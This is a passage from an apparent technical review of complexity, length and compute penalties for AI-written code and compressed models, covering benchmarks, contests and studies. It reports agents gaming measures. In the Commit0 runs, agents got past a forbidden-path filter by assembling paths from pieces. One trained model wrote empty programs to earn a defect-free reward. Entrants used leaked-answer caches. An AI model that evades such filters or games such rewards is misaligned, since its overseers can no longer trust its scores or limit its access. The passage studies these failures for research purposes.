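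The same procedure ran on six collections with description length, token count and cyclomatic complexity in turn as the score. Choosing by description length also lowered the other two measures, but choosing by either of those did not minimize description length, perhaps because dense code saves tokens but makes each remaining token harder to predict. In a fuller run on ten collections, description length fell to 0.53 of its original value and token count to 0.66, so bits per token fell by about 20%. The remaining code had become more conventional as well as shorter. Adding boilerplate would also lower bits per token, but it could not have lowered the token count.

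However, picking the best of eight is weak selection. All eight candidates come from a model that writes fairly ordinary Python, so they rarely include anything as extreme as a packed program. The result supports using description length to rank normal rewrites, but it provides little evidence of how the measure would perform over hundreds of rounds of search.

This mild selection still left some questionable functions in the libraries. A library had about ten functions, each called by about five programs on average, but 38% of the functions were used only once. A function used once normally adds bits, because it needs a header and a call but doesn't replace any duplicate code. But Librarian scores each rewrite as a whole, so a rewrite that adds a useless function can still score well if it also adds a very useful one.

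A separate experiment tested whether the libraries help with new problems. It added a step to REGAL, an earlier system that learns libraries from small programs. The step samples five rewrites and keeps the one with the lowest description length. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of held-out drawing problems solved rose from 49.3% to 69.9%, and the share of date-handling problems from 90.2% to 94.7%. This is good evidence that selection helped. But the experiment didn't try choosing among the same five rewrites by token count, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on description length in particular.

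Description length also agreed best with human preferences, and token count came reasonably close. The evidence is thin because only four judges, who had all co-written the paper, compared 19 pairs of rewrites. They didn't know the scores, and they were instructed to look for reusable functions and not to assume that shorter main programs were better. But the pairs included the rewrites with the highest and lowest scores from the language model, so the two versions tended to differ most on description length, the measure that agreed best with the judges.

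Coding agents did much worse when they planned and carried out the refactoring themselves. On the contest programs, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the description length by 7%, and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini lowered it by 17% but left programs that passed only 74% of their tests. On whole repositories, all 17 attempts in the published results increased the description length, to between 1.2 and 9.1 times the original. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Claude Code sometimes wrote a library, imported it, and then repeated the library's code instead of calling it. The two-part total includes both copies, but a measure that left out the library would not count the duplication.

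### How agents' code grows over successive extensions

*SlopCodeBench* measures what happens when agents repeatedly extend their own code without a complexity penalty. It has 36 problems, split into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but no record of the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only outward behaviour, and the agent can't see the tests. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add support for JavaScript and C++, then for patterns that match the structure of code, and then further features. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to build on that code when it adds the other languages.

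The benchmark's erosion measure gives each function a mass,

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. The square root keeps length from dominating. For the delivery-fee function, the if-chain has 26 lines and a complexity of 13, so its mass is about 66 and its erosion is 1. The version with four helper functions has a total mass of about 45, and since no function exceeds 10, its erosion is 0. Both versions contain the same 12 tests.

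Adding simple functions to a program can also lower its erosion. If complex functions hold 60 of 100 units of mass, erosion is 0.6, and adding simple functions with 100 units of mass lowers it to 0.3.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 rules for wasteful patterns, such as copying a list unnecessarily. *SlopCodeBench* keeps the two measures separate because each can rise without the other, and because combined scores don't show which problem a program has. One such score is the Maintainability Index, an older formula that merges several counts into one number. A penalty that uses both measures therefore needs two weights instead of one.

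Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used Python's standard module for reading command-line options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced the module with a hand-written loop that handled seven options, each with two nearly identical branches, and it never wrote a helper for them.

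Across 473 open-source Python projects, erosion averaged 0.34 and verbosity 0.19, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents. The agents' figures also grew several times faster, but the growth rates are only roughly comparable because each checkpoint adds a whole feature, while the human figures come from sampled commits of any size.

How much complexity grows also depends on the task. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language-model agents rewrite game-playing programs over ten rounds, with no penalty on complexity. Cyclomatic complexity rose for most of the run in a game of collecting coins on a grid. It fell steadily in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because agents found that simple strategies that copied the opponent's last move worked about as well as elaborate ones. A penalty probably matters less when the best available solution is short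 and easy to find.

A prompt in *SlopCodeBench* that listed wordy and over-engineered patterns to avoid cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints the model solved completely also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2% (11 checkpoints). GPT-5.3 Codex's erosion fell from 0.64 to 0.42, and it solved as many checkpoints as before. In most cases, though, quality still declined from checkpoint to checkpoint at about the same rate as without the prompt. The agents started with cleaner code, but the prompt gave them no information about the state of the code at later steps.

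### Complexity reports during the work

Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, supplied that information. Whenever an agent changed code, a tool measured the functions it had touched and put a short report into its context. The experiment had five arms:

| Arm | Message after each change to the code |
|---|---|
| No message | None |
| Reminder | General advice on readable, testable code |
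| Complexity | The same advice, plus a list of changed functions with a complexity above 6 |
| Coverage | The same advice, plus a list of changed lines that the agent's own tests never run |
| Both | The same advice, plus both lists |

The reminder arm is an important control because frequent advice might change an agent's habits even without any measurement. Every arm used the same four models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models attempted 25 tasks from Commit0, where an agent rebuilds a Python library from its specification, 35 problems from *SlopCodeBench*, and 35 tasks from SWE-EVO, where an agent updates a published project to its next release.

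Agents acted on the reports. With the complexity list alone, they went back to 87–94% of the listed functions on *SlopCodeBench* and 54–88% on Commit0. Erosion fell sharply as a result. On *SlopCodeBench*, GPT-6 Luna's average erosion was 0.70 with the reminder and almost zero with the complexity list. The reductions on Commit0 were smaller but clear for all four models. On SWE-EVO, erosion fell by a few thousandths, and the effect was statistically clear for only two of the four models. The reductions there were small partly because most of the code in the final project predated the agent's work.

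On *SlopCodeBench*, the reminder alone lowered Claude Haiku 5.5's erosion by 0.383, and adding the complexity list lowered it by only another 0.045. Coverage reports raised erosion on that benchmark for the other three models, so pressure to improve coverage made another aspect of quality worse.

Chapados and colleagues found no detectable effect on correctness for any model, as measured by tests the agents couldn't see. Moderate effects in either direction remain possible, since many of the intervals for single models span ten percentage points or more. On *SlopCodeBench*, agents given both reports scored an average of 1.7 points below those given the reminder, with an interval from −3.6 to +0.1, and two alternative analyses showed a small but statistically clear loss. With the complexity list alone, the average difference was +0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +1.8. If correctness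 does fall, the combination of reports seems to be the cause.

### Putting the helper functions back

Splitting a function lowers erosion without removing a branch, so Chapados and colleagues checked how much of the improvement came from splitting. In both arms, they measured the programs as if every function with only one caller had been inlined, meaning that its code was placed inside that caller. Inlining the fee function's four helpers would merge them back into one chain of 12 tests and return erosion to 1.

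The table compares the complexity list with the reminder alone.

| Benchmark | Model | Change in erosion | Change after inlining | Total branches | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.134 | −0.023 | +1% | +3% |
| Commit0 | GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.124 | −0.029 | 0% | +4% |
| Commit0 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.065 | −0.011 | +4% | +6% |
| Commit0 | GPT-6 Luna | −0.268 | −0.075 | −16% | −4% |
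| *SlopCodeBench* | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.424 | −0.044 | −16% | −7% |
| *SlopCodeBench* | GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.527 | −0.076 | −16% | −3% |
| *SlopCodeBench* | Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.043 | −0.029 | −4% | −7% |
| *SlopCodeBench* | GPT-6 Luna | −0.692 | −0.063 | −14% | −4% |

When the arm with both reports is included, 3–46% of the difference in erosion on Commit0 remained after inlining. On *SlopCodeBench*, 8–18% remained for every model except Claude Haiku 5.5, which had little erosion left to reduce. Most of the measured improvement therefore depends on functions with a single caller.

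Not all of that should be called evasion, because the audit also undoes sensible divisions, including helpers that the libraries' original authors wrote. Erosion also has a threshold, so it can miss real simplification. If feedback leads an agent to reduce tangled code from complexity 60 to 50 and split it into ten functions, inlining them produces one function of complexity 50, which still counts in full as eroded.

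The total branch count doesn't have this weakness, because splitting leaves it unchanged. On *SlopCodeBench*, it fell by 14–21% for the three models with high erosion, across both arms that received the complexity list, and the code also got somewhat shorter. On Commit0, only GPT-6 Luna showed a similar fall. DeepSeek and GLM had almost the same number of branches as before, in slightly more lines, so the feedback mainly rearranged their code.

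A fall in branches is also ambiguous, because merging duplicated branches and moving them into a table both lower the total. The reminder recommended "lookup tables, or dispatch functions" for repeated cases, the same change that took the fee function from 13 to 1. Neither the inlining audit nor the branch count can distinguish merging from moving. The tables may well be improvements, but someone would have to read the code to know.

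Chapados and colleagues reviewed the 20 largest reductions from the DeepSeek and GLM runs. In 17 of them, the agent had divided the code into named parts that made sense on their own and could be tested separately. The sample is small, and the largest reductions may not be typical, but this result makes widespread gaming of the measure unlikely.

The agents also had reasons to divide code sensibly that a search would not give them. Nobody subtracted points or discarded a run for complexity, and the advice in every report put correctness first and warned against "arbitrary one-line wrappers". A penalty includes no such advice, and it would reward a program split into meaningless pieces exactly as much as one split sensibly. After many rounds of selection, the proportion of sensible divisions could be much lower than 17 in 20.

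Building the inlining audit into the penalty would also be unsafe, because an agent could defeat it by calling each helper from a second place, even in code that never runs. The audit was informative in this experiment partly because it did not influence what the agents wrote.

In the Commit0 runs, a filter checked commands for forbidden path names to keep agents away from hidden tests and finished code. Agents routinely got past it by assembling the paths from pieces, and the researchers had to exclude 36 runs. On the other two benchmarks, operating-system isolation blocked every attempt. A complexity counter that recognizes forbidden functions such as "exec" only by their names would have the same weakness as the filter.

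### Training models on shorter code

Training builds a preference for short code into the model, so it affects every program the model writes. In *ShortCoder*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B, a small code model, on 828 pairs of original and shortened Python programs. The shortening follows ten rules, which include merging assignments ("a = b = c = 1"), turning a four-line "if" into a conditional expression, replacing loops with list comprehensions, and looking up dictionary keys with "get" without first testing for them. Most of these are forms of packing.

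The trained model's answers to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, averaged 162 tokens, compared with 198 for the original model. It solved 61% of the problems on the first attempt, up from 47%. The higher solve rate can't be attributed to shorter code, because the training pairs were also worked solutions to similar small problems.

The "generated" token counts that Liu and colleagues report appear to include the prompt. When they put the shortening rules in the prompt, they reported 485 generated tokens with the rules and 892 with rules and examples, but those prompts were themselves 451 and 853 tokens long. In all four methods compared, the generated count exceeds the prompt length by only 34 to 62 tokens. If so, the prompt with rules produced the shortest code, about 34 tokens against 48 for the trained model, and counting the prompt reversed their ranking even though nobody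 was trying to exploit the measure.

Four experienced programmers rated the readability of 50 samples. The trained model scored 2.70 for comprehensibility and 2.71 for clarity, and the untrained model with the rules in its prompt scored 2.70 and 2.72. The two models are practically the same on both criteria, although Liu and colleagues describe their method as significantly better on all the criteria rated. The ratings suggest that mild packing doesn't make small functions harder to read.

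Other work shortens the notation without changing the program. *Token Sugar* (2025) replaces common, wordy patterns with a shorthand that a tool can expand back into the original code. This can be a good way to save model tokens, but the lower token count is not evidence of a simpler program. A token penalty would reward the shorthand unless tokens were counted after expansion.

*CodeGolf Bench* (2026) comes closest to making length the only objective. It draws on a website where programmers compete to write the shortest working program, with 115 problems and 60 languages, and ranks models against the human entries. A high rank shows skill at compression. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* calls the results of the same game in Perl "famously incomprehensible".

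Training on a quality measure alone can fail completely. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model when an automatic checker found no defects in its code. In early experiments, the model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments, which contain no defects. An empty program also minimizes a size penalty, and the populations of one-node formulas in the previous section came close to that extreme.

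Their remedy was to combine the checker's verdict with the share of tests passed:

reward = α · (1 if the checker finds no defects, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) · (share of tests passed).

With equal weights, an empty program that runs but fails every test still gets 0.5, the same score as a program that passes every test but has one defect. A program that passes half the tests and has a defect gets 0.25. Early in training, when most programs are poor, training could therefore still favor empty programs. The full system worked well in the reported experiments, so the tests were evidently enough to steer the model away from them. Librarian's rule is stricter because it rejects any rewrite that passes fewer tests than the original, however simple the rewrite is.

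Length can also affect a reward based on readability judgements without anyone noticing. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving the quality of model-written code, notes that comment density and complexity measures correlate with length, so a model trained on such judgements may partly be learning to write programs of a certain size. The review found no study of code that controls for length.

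### Whether lower counts help the next edit

The usual argument for simple code is that it makes later changes easier. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) tested this with pairs of repositories that behave identically but differ in how many warnings they get from SonarQube, an automatic code checker. Both researchers work for SonarSource, the company that makes SonarQube. For three pairs, an agent degraded a clean repository by merging helpers into their callers, duplicating logic and adding dead code. For the other three, an agent cleaned up a messy repository. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 trials in total.

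The agent passed about the same share of hidden tests on cleaner code (91.3%) as on messier code (92.1%). On the cleaner code, it used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens, and it returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

The token savings are modest compared with the noise. Six control tasks, which involved parts of the code that were the same on both sides, still took 3.8% more input tokens on the cleaner side. Of the other 27 tasks, 16 took fewer input tokens on the cleaner side and 11 took more.

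Results also depended on the kind of task. The agent used 10.7% fewer input tokens on the cleaner code when a change spanned several modules, but 1.8% more when the work centred on one very complex function or class. Trivedi and Schmitt explain that cleaning up such a function spreads its logic over more methods without removing it, so the agent has more places to read.

Two of their cases show when splitting code helps the agent. In a library for Java bytecode, the cleanup replaced two enormous "switch" statements with short dispatchers and about ten named helpers each. The agent could then search for the right helper by name, and it used 35% fewer input tokens, although one of the files had become longer. In a job-scheduling system, the cleanup added helpers around a complicated piece of logic but left the logic itself in place. The agent then used 8% more input tokens, even though both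 edits would look like progress to someone counting warnings.

In the study's pair with the largest gap in complexity, the cleaner version had 45,600 lines and the messier one 38,400, so a penalty on line count would have favored the messier version. The study instead measured cognitive complexity, which is related to cyclomatic complexity but also penalizes nesting. It was 34 per thousand lines in the cleaner version and 217 in the messier one. The agent used 29% fewer input tokens on the cleaner version.

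*SlopCodeBench*, by contrast, found that erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.02) and only a weak one with the next checkpoint's cost (0.17). Plain line count correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50). Changing the threshold or the weight given to function length made little difference to the erosion results. Some of line count's advantage probably arises because later checkpoints have both more code and more requirements to satisfy.

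The two results are compatible. Line count measures how much an agent may have to read, which matters when programs vary widely in size. Trivedi and Schmitt kept each program's behaviour fixed and changed only its organization, which is closer to using a penalty to choose between two versions of the same program. But their tasks were single edits, so they don't show whether the savings would build up or disappear over the hundreds of edits a self-modified program goes through.

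## Contests with a limit on program and model size

Public contests test a size measure harder than the experiments so far, because hundreds of people look for gaps in the rules at once and can copy what others find. In spring 2026, OpenAI ran the Parameter Golf contest, in which participants trained the best language model they could within a fixed file size. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants, the vast majority of whom mentioned using coding agents. An older contest, the Hutter Prize, pays people who compress a fixed sample of Wikipedia into fewer bytes than the previous winner. Both contests count the program and its data together, so moving data out of the code doesn't lower the total.

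### Sixteen million bytes

Parameter Golf ran from 18 March to 30 April. The official terms (OpenAI, 2026) limited the weights and training code together to 16 MB (16,000,000 bytes), and training to ten minutes on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. The size limit counted the code as plain text and the weights after compression. Evaluation had its own ten-minute limit. During evaluation, a program had no network access and could use only the data in its 16 MB.

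The score was the number of bits per byte of text,

score = −Σ log₂ p / (bytes of text),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. This is the code length under a language model described earlier, divided by the length of the text, so lower is better. Dividing by bytes stops entrants from improving their score just by cutting the text into longer tokens. But a mistake in the byte count still helps. If tokens average 2.4 bytes and a program counts 2.5, its score improves by 4% with the same predictions. Entrants who changed the way their program cut up the text therefore had to prove that they had counted correctly.

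*Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) collected all 2,037 submissions. The best score that OpenAI verified by the deadline was 1.058, down from 1.2244 for the starting program. A new record had to beat the old one by a minimum margin over several training runs, which guarded against lucky runs. But entrants could test their programs on the evaluation text throughout the contest, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other text.

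Imported libraries didn't count toward the size limit, because only one script counted as code. For example, 310 submissions compressed their weights with Brotli, a standard compression tool, and only the line or so of code that called it counted. Everyone could use the same libraries, so this probably distorted the ranking very little. A library containing trained weights would have been a serious loophole, but the rule against outside data prohibited it.

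Entrants had little to gain from compressing their source code. Maio's *Return to the Competition*, an entrant's account, describes a submission with 1,457 lines of code and 27 million parameters. At 40 characters per line, the code would take about 58,000 bytes, or 0.4% of the limit. Halving the code would make room for roughly 39,000 more parameters at six bits each, an increase of about 0.1%.

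### More model in the same file

The starting program stored each weight in 8 bits. Going down to 6 bits saved about 4 MB, which entrants used to widen the layers and increase their number from nine to eleven. Rounding a finished model that coarsely makes its predictions worse, so they simulated the rounding during training to let the model adjust. They then reduced the size further with ordinary file compression. Maio's model had 27 million parameters, which would take 20.25 MB at 6 bits each, so compression had to remove at least another fifth. One version came to 16.1 MB, and Maio halved a lookup table to get it under the limit.

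Under a byte limit, entrants can fit more parameters by storing each one less precisely, but lowering the precision further eventually stops helping. Submissions with one-bit weights scored 0.071 worse on average than those without them. Paudel and Sheshappanavar warn that such differences are only correlations, since techniques that appeared late were mostly used in submissions that were already strong.

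Some entrants used the weight sharing described earlier. In one submission that OpenAI highlights, the model began repeating its fourth and fifth layers midway through training, with some separate weights for the repeats. OpenAI calls it the first accepted leaderboard entry to make repeated layers work effectively. The contest also has a time limit, so each repeat leaves less time for training. Under a size limit alone, entrants could have repeated layers as often as they liked. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that submissions with one layer shared across the whole model scored 0.098 worse on average than the others.

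Entrants also improved their scores by using more computation during evaluation. The usual method cuts the text into blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the model predicts each token from about 512 earlier tokens on average. Moving the block forward 64 tokens at a time gives each newly scored token at least 960 earlier tokens of context. This improved the score by 0.032 without changing the model, but required 16 times as many passes through it.

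### Learning from text already scored

A program can also keep learning while OpenAI tests it. In score-first training, it scores a chunk of the evaluation text, trains on that chunk, and moves on to the next. This training happens after the size measurement, so the weights that score the last chunk can contain information that was not in the 16 MB file.

OpenAI accepted this method. One early submission adjusted a small set of extra weights and reset them at the start of each document. CodeSOTA's *PR #1413 · SP8192 + QK-Gain 5 + Legal Score-First TTT*, an index page for a later submission, lists scoring each chunk before any update as one of its conditions. Training before scoring, as Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe it, would break that rule. The order matters because, when scoring comes first, someone decompressing the text could do the same training on the part already recovered, without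 extra information.

The SLOT method broke this rule. It left the model unchanged but fitted 1,536 extra numbers to each window of text, including the 96 new tokens it was about to score. At the starting program's average of 2.4 bytes per token, 96 tokens are about 1,840 bits, so SLOT had almost one adjustable number per bit of new text. Maio's score fell from 1.1229 to 0.7406, and to 0.6633 in a version Maio considered too aggressive to submit.

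Another participant had changed one of the tokens to be predicted and found that predictions at other positions changed too, which showed that the program was using answers it shouldn't have had yet. Maio then fitted the extra numbers only to text already scored and got 1.1775, compared with 1.1602 without SLOT. Maio calls this an improvement of 0.017, but lower is better, so the printed score is slightly worse. On either reading, the correction removed nearly all of the original gain.

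### The dispute over hashed n-gram caches

An n-gram cache is a table that counts how often each token has followed each short sequence so far. A program can mix these frequencies with the model's predictions, which helps when the text repeats. Many entrants used hashed caches, where a formula converts the sequence and the next token into a slot number. Different combinations can land in the same slot, which adds their counts together.

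OpenAI disallowed these caches on 27 March, and Maio's submission, which had scored 0.9642, lost its standing that day. The stated reason was that the probabilities were wrong. The programs used the correct next token to decide how to mix the two predictions, which leaked the answer. They also looked up only the correct token, so nothing made the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1.

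Suppose there are 1,024 possible tokens and the slots are so crowded that any token would get a probability of 0.5 if it were the correct one. The score then counts one bit for the correct token. But the probabilities of all the tokens add up to 512, and by Kraft's inequality only two tokens can have one-bit codewords, so nobody could recover the text from the number of bits counted. In OpenAI's list of submissions from 27 March, one had a claimed score of 0.00000035, which would compress a gigabyte of text to about 350 bits.

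That submission also scored the text again after filling its cache. The organizers ruled out two-pass methods like this because, on the second pass, the cache already contains the tokens the program has to predict.

None of these rulings was about hidden size. A cache that gives valid probabilities and adds each token only after scoring it would avoid the faults OpenAI objected to, even if it grew to many times 16 MB. Whether that memory should count depends on the purpose of the limit. It shouldn't count if the aim is compression, because the decompressor can rebuild the cache from the text it has already recovered, but it matters as much as the file if the aim is to run the model on a small device. OpenAI in effect chose not to count information gathered during evaluation when it allowed score-first training.

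The rulings also cast doubt on one of Paudel and Sheshappanavar's main results. Among the 429 submissions with the best scores in their data, the benefit of most techniques shrank to almost nothing, but one kind of n-gram method still had an advantage of 0.080. Paudel and Sheshappanavar had removed only scores below 0.9 as suspicious, and most of the remaining scores were self-reported. A disallowed submission with a score like Maio's 0.9642 could pass that filter. In *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, leon2k2k2k reported a similar fault in a later group of submissions, including their own.

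### How invalid ideas spread

OpenAI says that when an invalid submission got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it. A participant who reviewed 20 high-priority submissions in April found the faulty n-gram lookup in 11 of them. Copying is a likely explanation, although OpenAI doesn't say how many submissions copied an invalid idea.

Slow reviewing probably made this worse. According to Maio, when OpenAI disallowed the caches on 27 March, it hadn't updated the official leaderboard since 19 March. On some days, hundreds of submissions arrived, too many to check by hand, so OpenAI built a bot based on Codex to flag submissions for human review.

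The same thing can happen inside an automated search if a program with an invalid score becomes a parent. Its descendants inherit the fault and can outcompete programs with valid scores before anyone notices. Whoever runs the search then has to remove the original program and check its descendants.

### Why the Hutter Prize counts the compressor too

Entrants for the Hutter Prize submit a compressor that turns enwik9, a one-gigabyte file of Wikipedia text, into an archive that must recreate the file exactly without any other input. The score is the combined size of the compressor and the archive, which includes the decompressor. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the record is 110,793,128 bytes, set by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix. They won €7,950. *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix*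 (Bowery, 2024) lists 441,463 bytes for the compressor and 110,351,665 for the archive. The next winner must reduce the total by at least 1%.

The Hutter Prize counts the size of the decompressor as well as the archive. Its question-and-answer page, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, explains that otherwise an entrant could submit an empty archive and a one-gigabyte program that prints the file. Gwern points out in *hutter prize* that, under this rule, memorizing the answers only moves them from one part of the total to another.

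The compressor's size counts for a similar reason. Otherwise, an entrant could prepare the archive in advance with a huge amount of computation and submit a "compressor" that prints it. Entrants may also submit the decompressor separately, but its size then counts twice unless it is the same program as the compressor. Without the doubling, an entrant could put the whole archive in the decompressor and submit an almost empty compressor. The characters in command-line options also count, so entrants can't hide data there.

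Entrants may submit their programs as zip files, so all of them can use ordinary packing. *cmix-obias*, a more recent submission based on fx2-cmix, lists UPX, which compresses executable programs, among its build tools. According to the question page, shortening the decompressor can't save enough to win, because most decompressors are under 100,000 bytes. The compressor in the current record is over four times that size, but removing it entirely would save only 0.4%.

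### Size bought with time

The Hutter Prize also limits time and memory, because it is meant to reward better algorithms, and with unlimited computing power an entrant could instead keep trying shorter and shorter programs. Another reason is that many people can't afford large computers. The prize's question page discusses penalizing slow programs instead, using Levin's rule of one extra bit for each doubling of the running time. But the penalty for a program that takes 30 days would be only 21 bits more than for one that takes a second, which is less than three bytes out of 110 million.

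The Hutter Prize rules require each program to finish within 70,000/T hours, where T is the machine's score on a standard speed test. This is about 49 hours on one core of the Windows test laptop. Programs can use up to 10 GB of working memory but no GPU.

The related *Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney) ranks programs by the total size of the compressed file and the decompressor, with no limit on time or memory. *tufazip* (He, 2026) reached a total of 105,388,353 bytes, about 4.5% less than the 110,351,665 that Mahoney lists for fx2-cmix. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that compressing the file takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 GPUs, as does decompressing it.

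He's program combines the main methods from Parameter Golf. It stores a trained network of 34 million parameters in 4.33 MB, about one bit per parameter. It copies that network's two layers into twelve, which then learn separately as the program works through the text. The resulting network has 163 million parameters. At 16 bits each, they would take up 326 MB, three times the total that He reported. The decompressor doesn't need a stored copy of them because it repeats the same learning.

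Counting the whole program rules out large models almost automatically. Gwern calculates that a model that is one terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte needs about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size. Enwik9 has only a thousandth of a terabyte. Similarly, if a program will be used on far more data than the test contains, a complexity penalty whose weight is based on the test alone can reject additions that would be worthwhile in use.

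### What the rules could not settle

The two contests close some of the same routes in different ways:

| Way to get a better result | Parameter Golf | Hutter Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Store answers in the program | Code and weights share one limit | Compressor and archive both count |
| Use data from elsewhere | No outside data during evaluation | No outside input, and command-line options count |
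| Use more computation | Ten minutes each for training and evaluation | Time limit adjusted for the machine, no GPU |
| Build up memory during the run | Allowed if scoring comes first | Allowed up to 10 GB |
| Claim impossible probabilities | Reviewers check the method | The archive has to recreate the file |

The last row probably explains why Parameter Golf had so much trouble with invalid scores. Its participants calculated how many bits a compressed file would need, but didn't have to produce the file and decompress it. Requiring this would have exposed the faulty caches, the two-pass methods and SLOT. But a decompressor has to recover each token before it can predict the next, while a scoring program can process many at once, so decompression might not have finished in ten minutes. A check that takes less computation is to test whether the probabilities add up to 1 and whether changing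 a token affects any prediction made before that token is scored.

Other questions had no such test. OpenAI allowed entrants to tune their settings over many runs before submitting, even though this took far more than ten minutes of computing. It reserved the right to disqualify people who tried thousands of random starting points and submitted only the best, but acknowledged that there was no perfectly clean line between this and allowed tuning. One late submission prepared hints from the evaluation text before its reported evaluation time began, which the rules didn't explicitly cover.

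OpenAI's terms let it settle any ambiguity at its sole discretion. The Hutter Prize allows at least 30 days for public comment and pays only for solutions that reflect "the spirit of the contest". Its founder, Marcus Hutter, makes the final decision. In *Re: HKCP Time* (2021), he accepted a program that had run for 67 hours on a machine where the limit was 60 hours, but said he probably wouldn't do so again. In the same message, he told another entrant that his program was too slow and asked him to halve its running time.

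## Programs scored on running time and computing cost

Under the contests' time limits, a program that finishes a minute early does no better than one that finishes a second early. A compute penalty favors programs that use less computation, as in the genetic-programming experiments that timed each formula. Whoever sets the penalty has to choose whether to count operations, time, memory or energy, because a program that uses less of one may use more of another.

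### Operations, time and energy

Operations are the easiest to count. Anyone can work out a neural network's operations from the sizes of its layers without running it, and the answer is the same on every machine. To measure wall-clock time, or actual elapsed time, someone must run the program. *The Efficiency Misnomer* notes that this time can depend on the hardware, the software framework and even the programmer's skill.

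Processor time is the sum of the time used by every core. If a job takes 10 seconds on one core and 2 seconds on eight, splitting it cuts wall-clock time by 80% but raises processor time from 10 core-seconds to 16. Energy use can fall or rise, depending on the machine. On a machine that draws 50 watts when idle and 10 more per busy core, it falls from 600 joules to 260. On one that draws 10 watts when idle and 20 more per busy core, it rises from 300 joules to 340.

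Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, timed convolutional layers, which slide a small filter of weights over an image. In one experiment they enlarged the filter and shrank the image in proportion to keep the number of operations constant. The time still rose with the size of the filter, because a GPU can process many positions in an image at once but can do less of the work within a filter in parallel. Layers with 150 input and output channels need 2.25 times as many operations as layers with 100. But once the filter was more than 19 pixels wide, the time for the 150-channel layers dropped from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds, and they ran faster than the 100-channel layers, possibly because NVIDIA's software switches between algorithms depending on the sizes involved. In another experiment, layers ran 17–20% faster if their number of output channels was a multiple of four, so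 going from 259 output channels to 260 probably saves time even though it adds operations.

*HALP* (2021) compares two layers of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, that have nearly the same number of operations, but one is 60% slower than the other. The paper also describes a type of convolution that needs far fewer operations than the standard type but takes almost as long, because the GPU spends the time fetching data from memory. A search that penalizes operation count could switch to such layers and gain almost no speed.

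Wall-clock time can change even when a program's code doesn't. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) took one version of GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules, and varied only the settings for building and running it. Its speed ranged from 0.29 to 2.12 times the baseline, a factor of about seven.

### AlphaDev's two rewards

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that built short sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. AlphaDev used program length as the score in some tasks and measured running time in others.

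For routines that sort a fixed number of items, AlphaDev lost points for each instruction. These routines have no branches, so every instruction runs exactly once. Across correct programs for sorting three to seven items, the correlation between length and running time was 0.98 or higher. AlphaDev shortened the three-item routine from 18 instructions to 17 and the five-item routine from 46 to 42.

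Routines that accept lists of different lengths need branches, and the length of these programs did not reliably predict their running time. Mankowitz and colleagues report correlations of 0.65 for lists of up to three items, −0.02 for up to four and −0.68 for up to five, where longer programs tended to be faster. This is plausible because a program with separate code for each list length is long but runs only the part it needs, while sharing code between the cases shortens the program but can add steps to each run. For these tasks AlphaDev therefore also trained on measured running time, and its routine for up to five items was 5.8% faster than the human benchmark.

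On one programming-contest problem, AlphaDev's program ran 12% faster than the human-written one, although it had 29 instructions and the human-written one had 13. AlphaDev's program used additions and subtractions in place of multiplications, which take the processor longer. A compute penalty would favour AlphaDev's program, while a length penalty would favour the human-written one.

Measuring running time takes a lot of computation. During training, each measurement used ten machines and 10,000 random inputs, so AlphaDev timed fewer than 0.002% of its programs and relied on a learned prediction for the rest. A rival search based on random edits was too slow to time programs as it ran, so it used length as a substitute and timed only the correct programs left at the end. This worked well for the routines without branches. Even for those routines, the shortest program wasn't always the most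 useful. The 43-instruction version of the five-item routine went into a standard C++ library because it led to more efficient C++ code than the 42-instruction version.

### Buying time with memory

A function with a 16-bit input has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a program can store every answer in a table. Suppose calculating an answer takes 1,000 steps, looking it up takes 5, and each answer fits in one byte. The table then cuts the time per call by 99.5% and adds 65,536 bytes of data.

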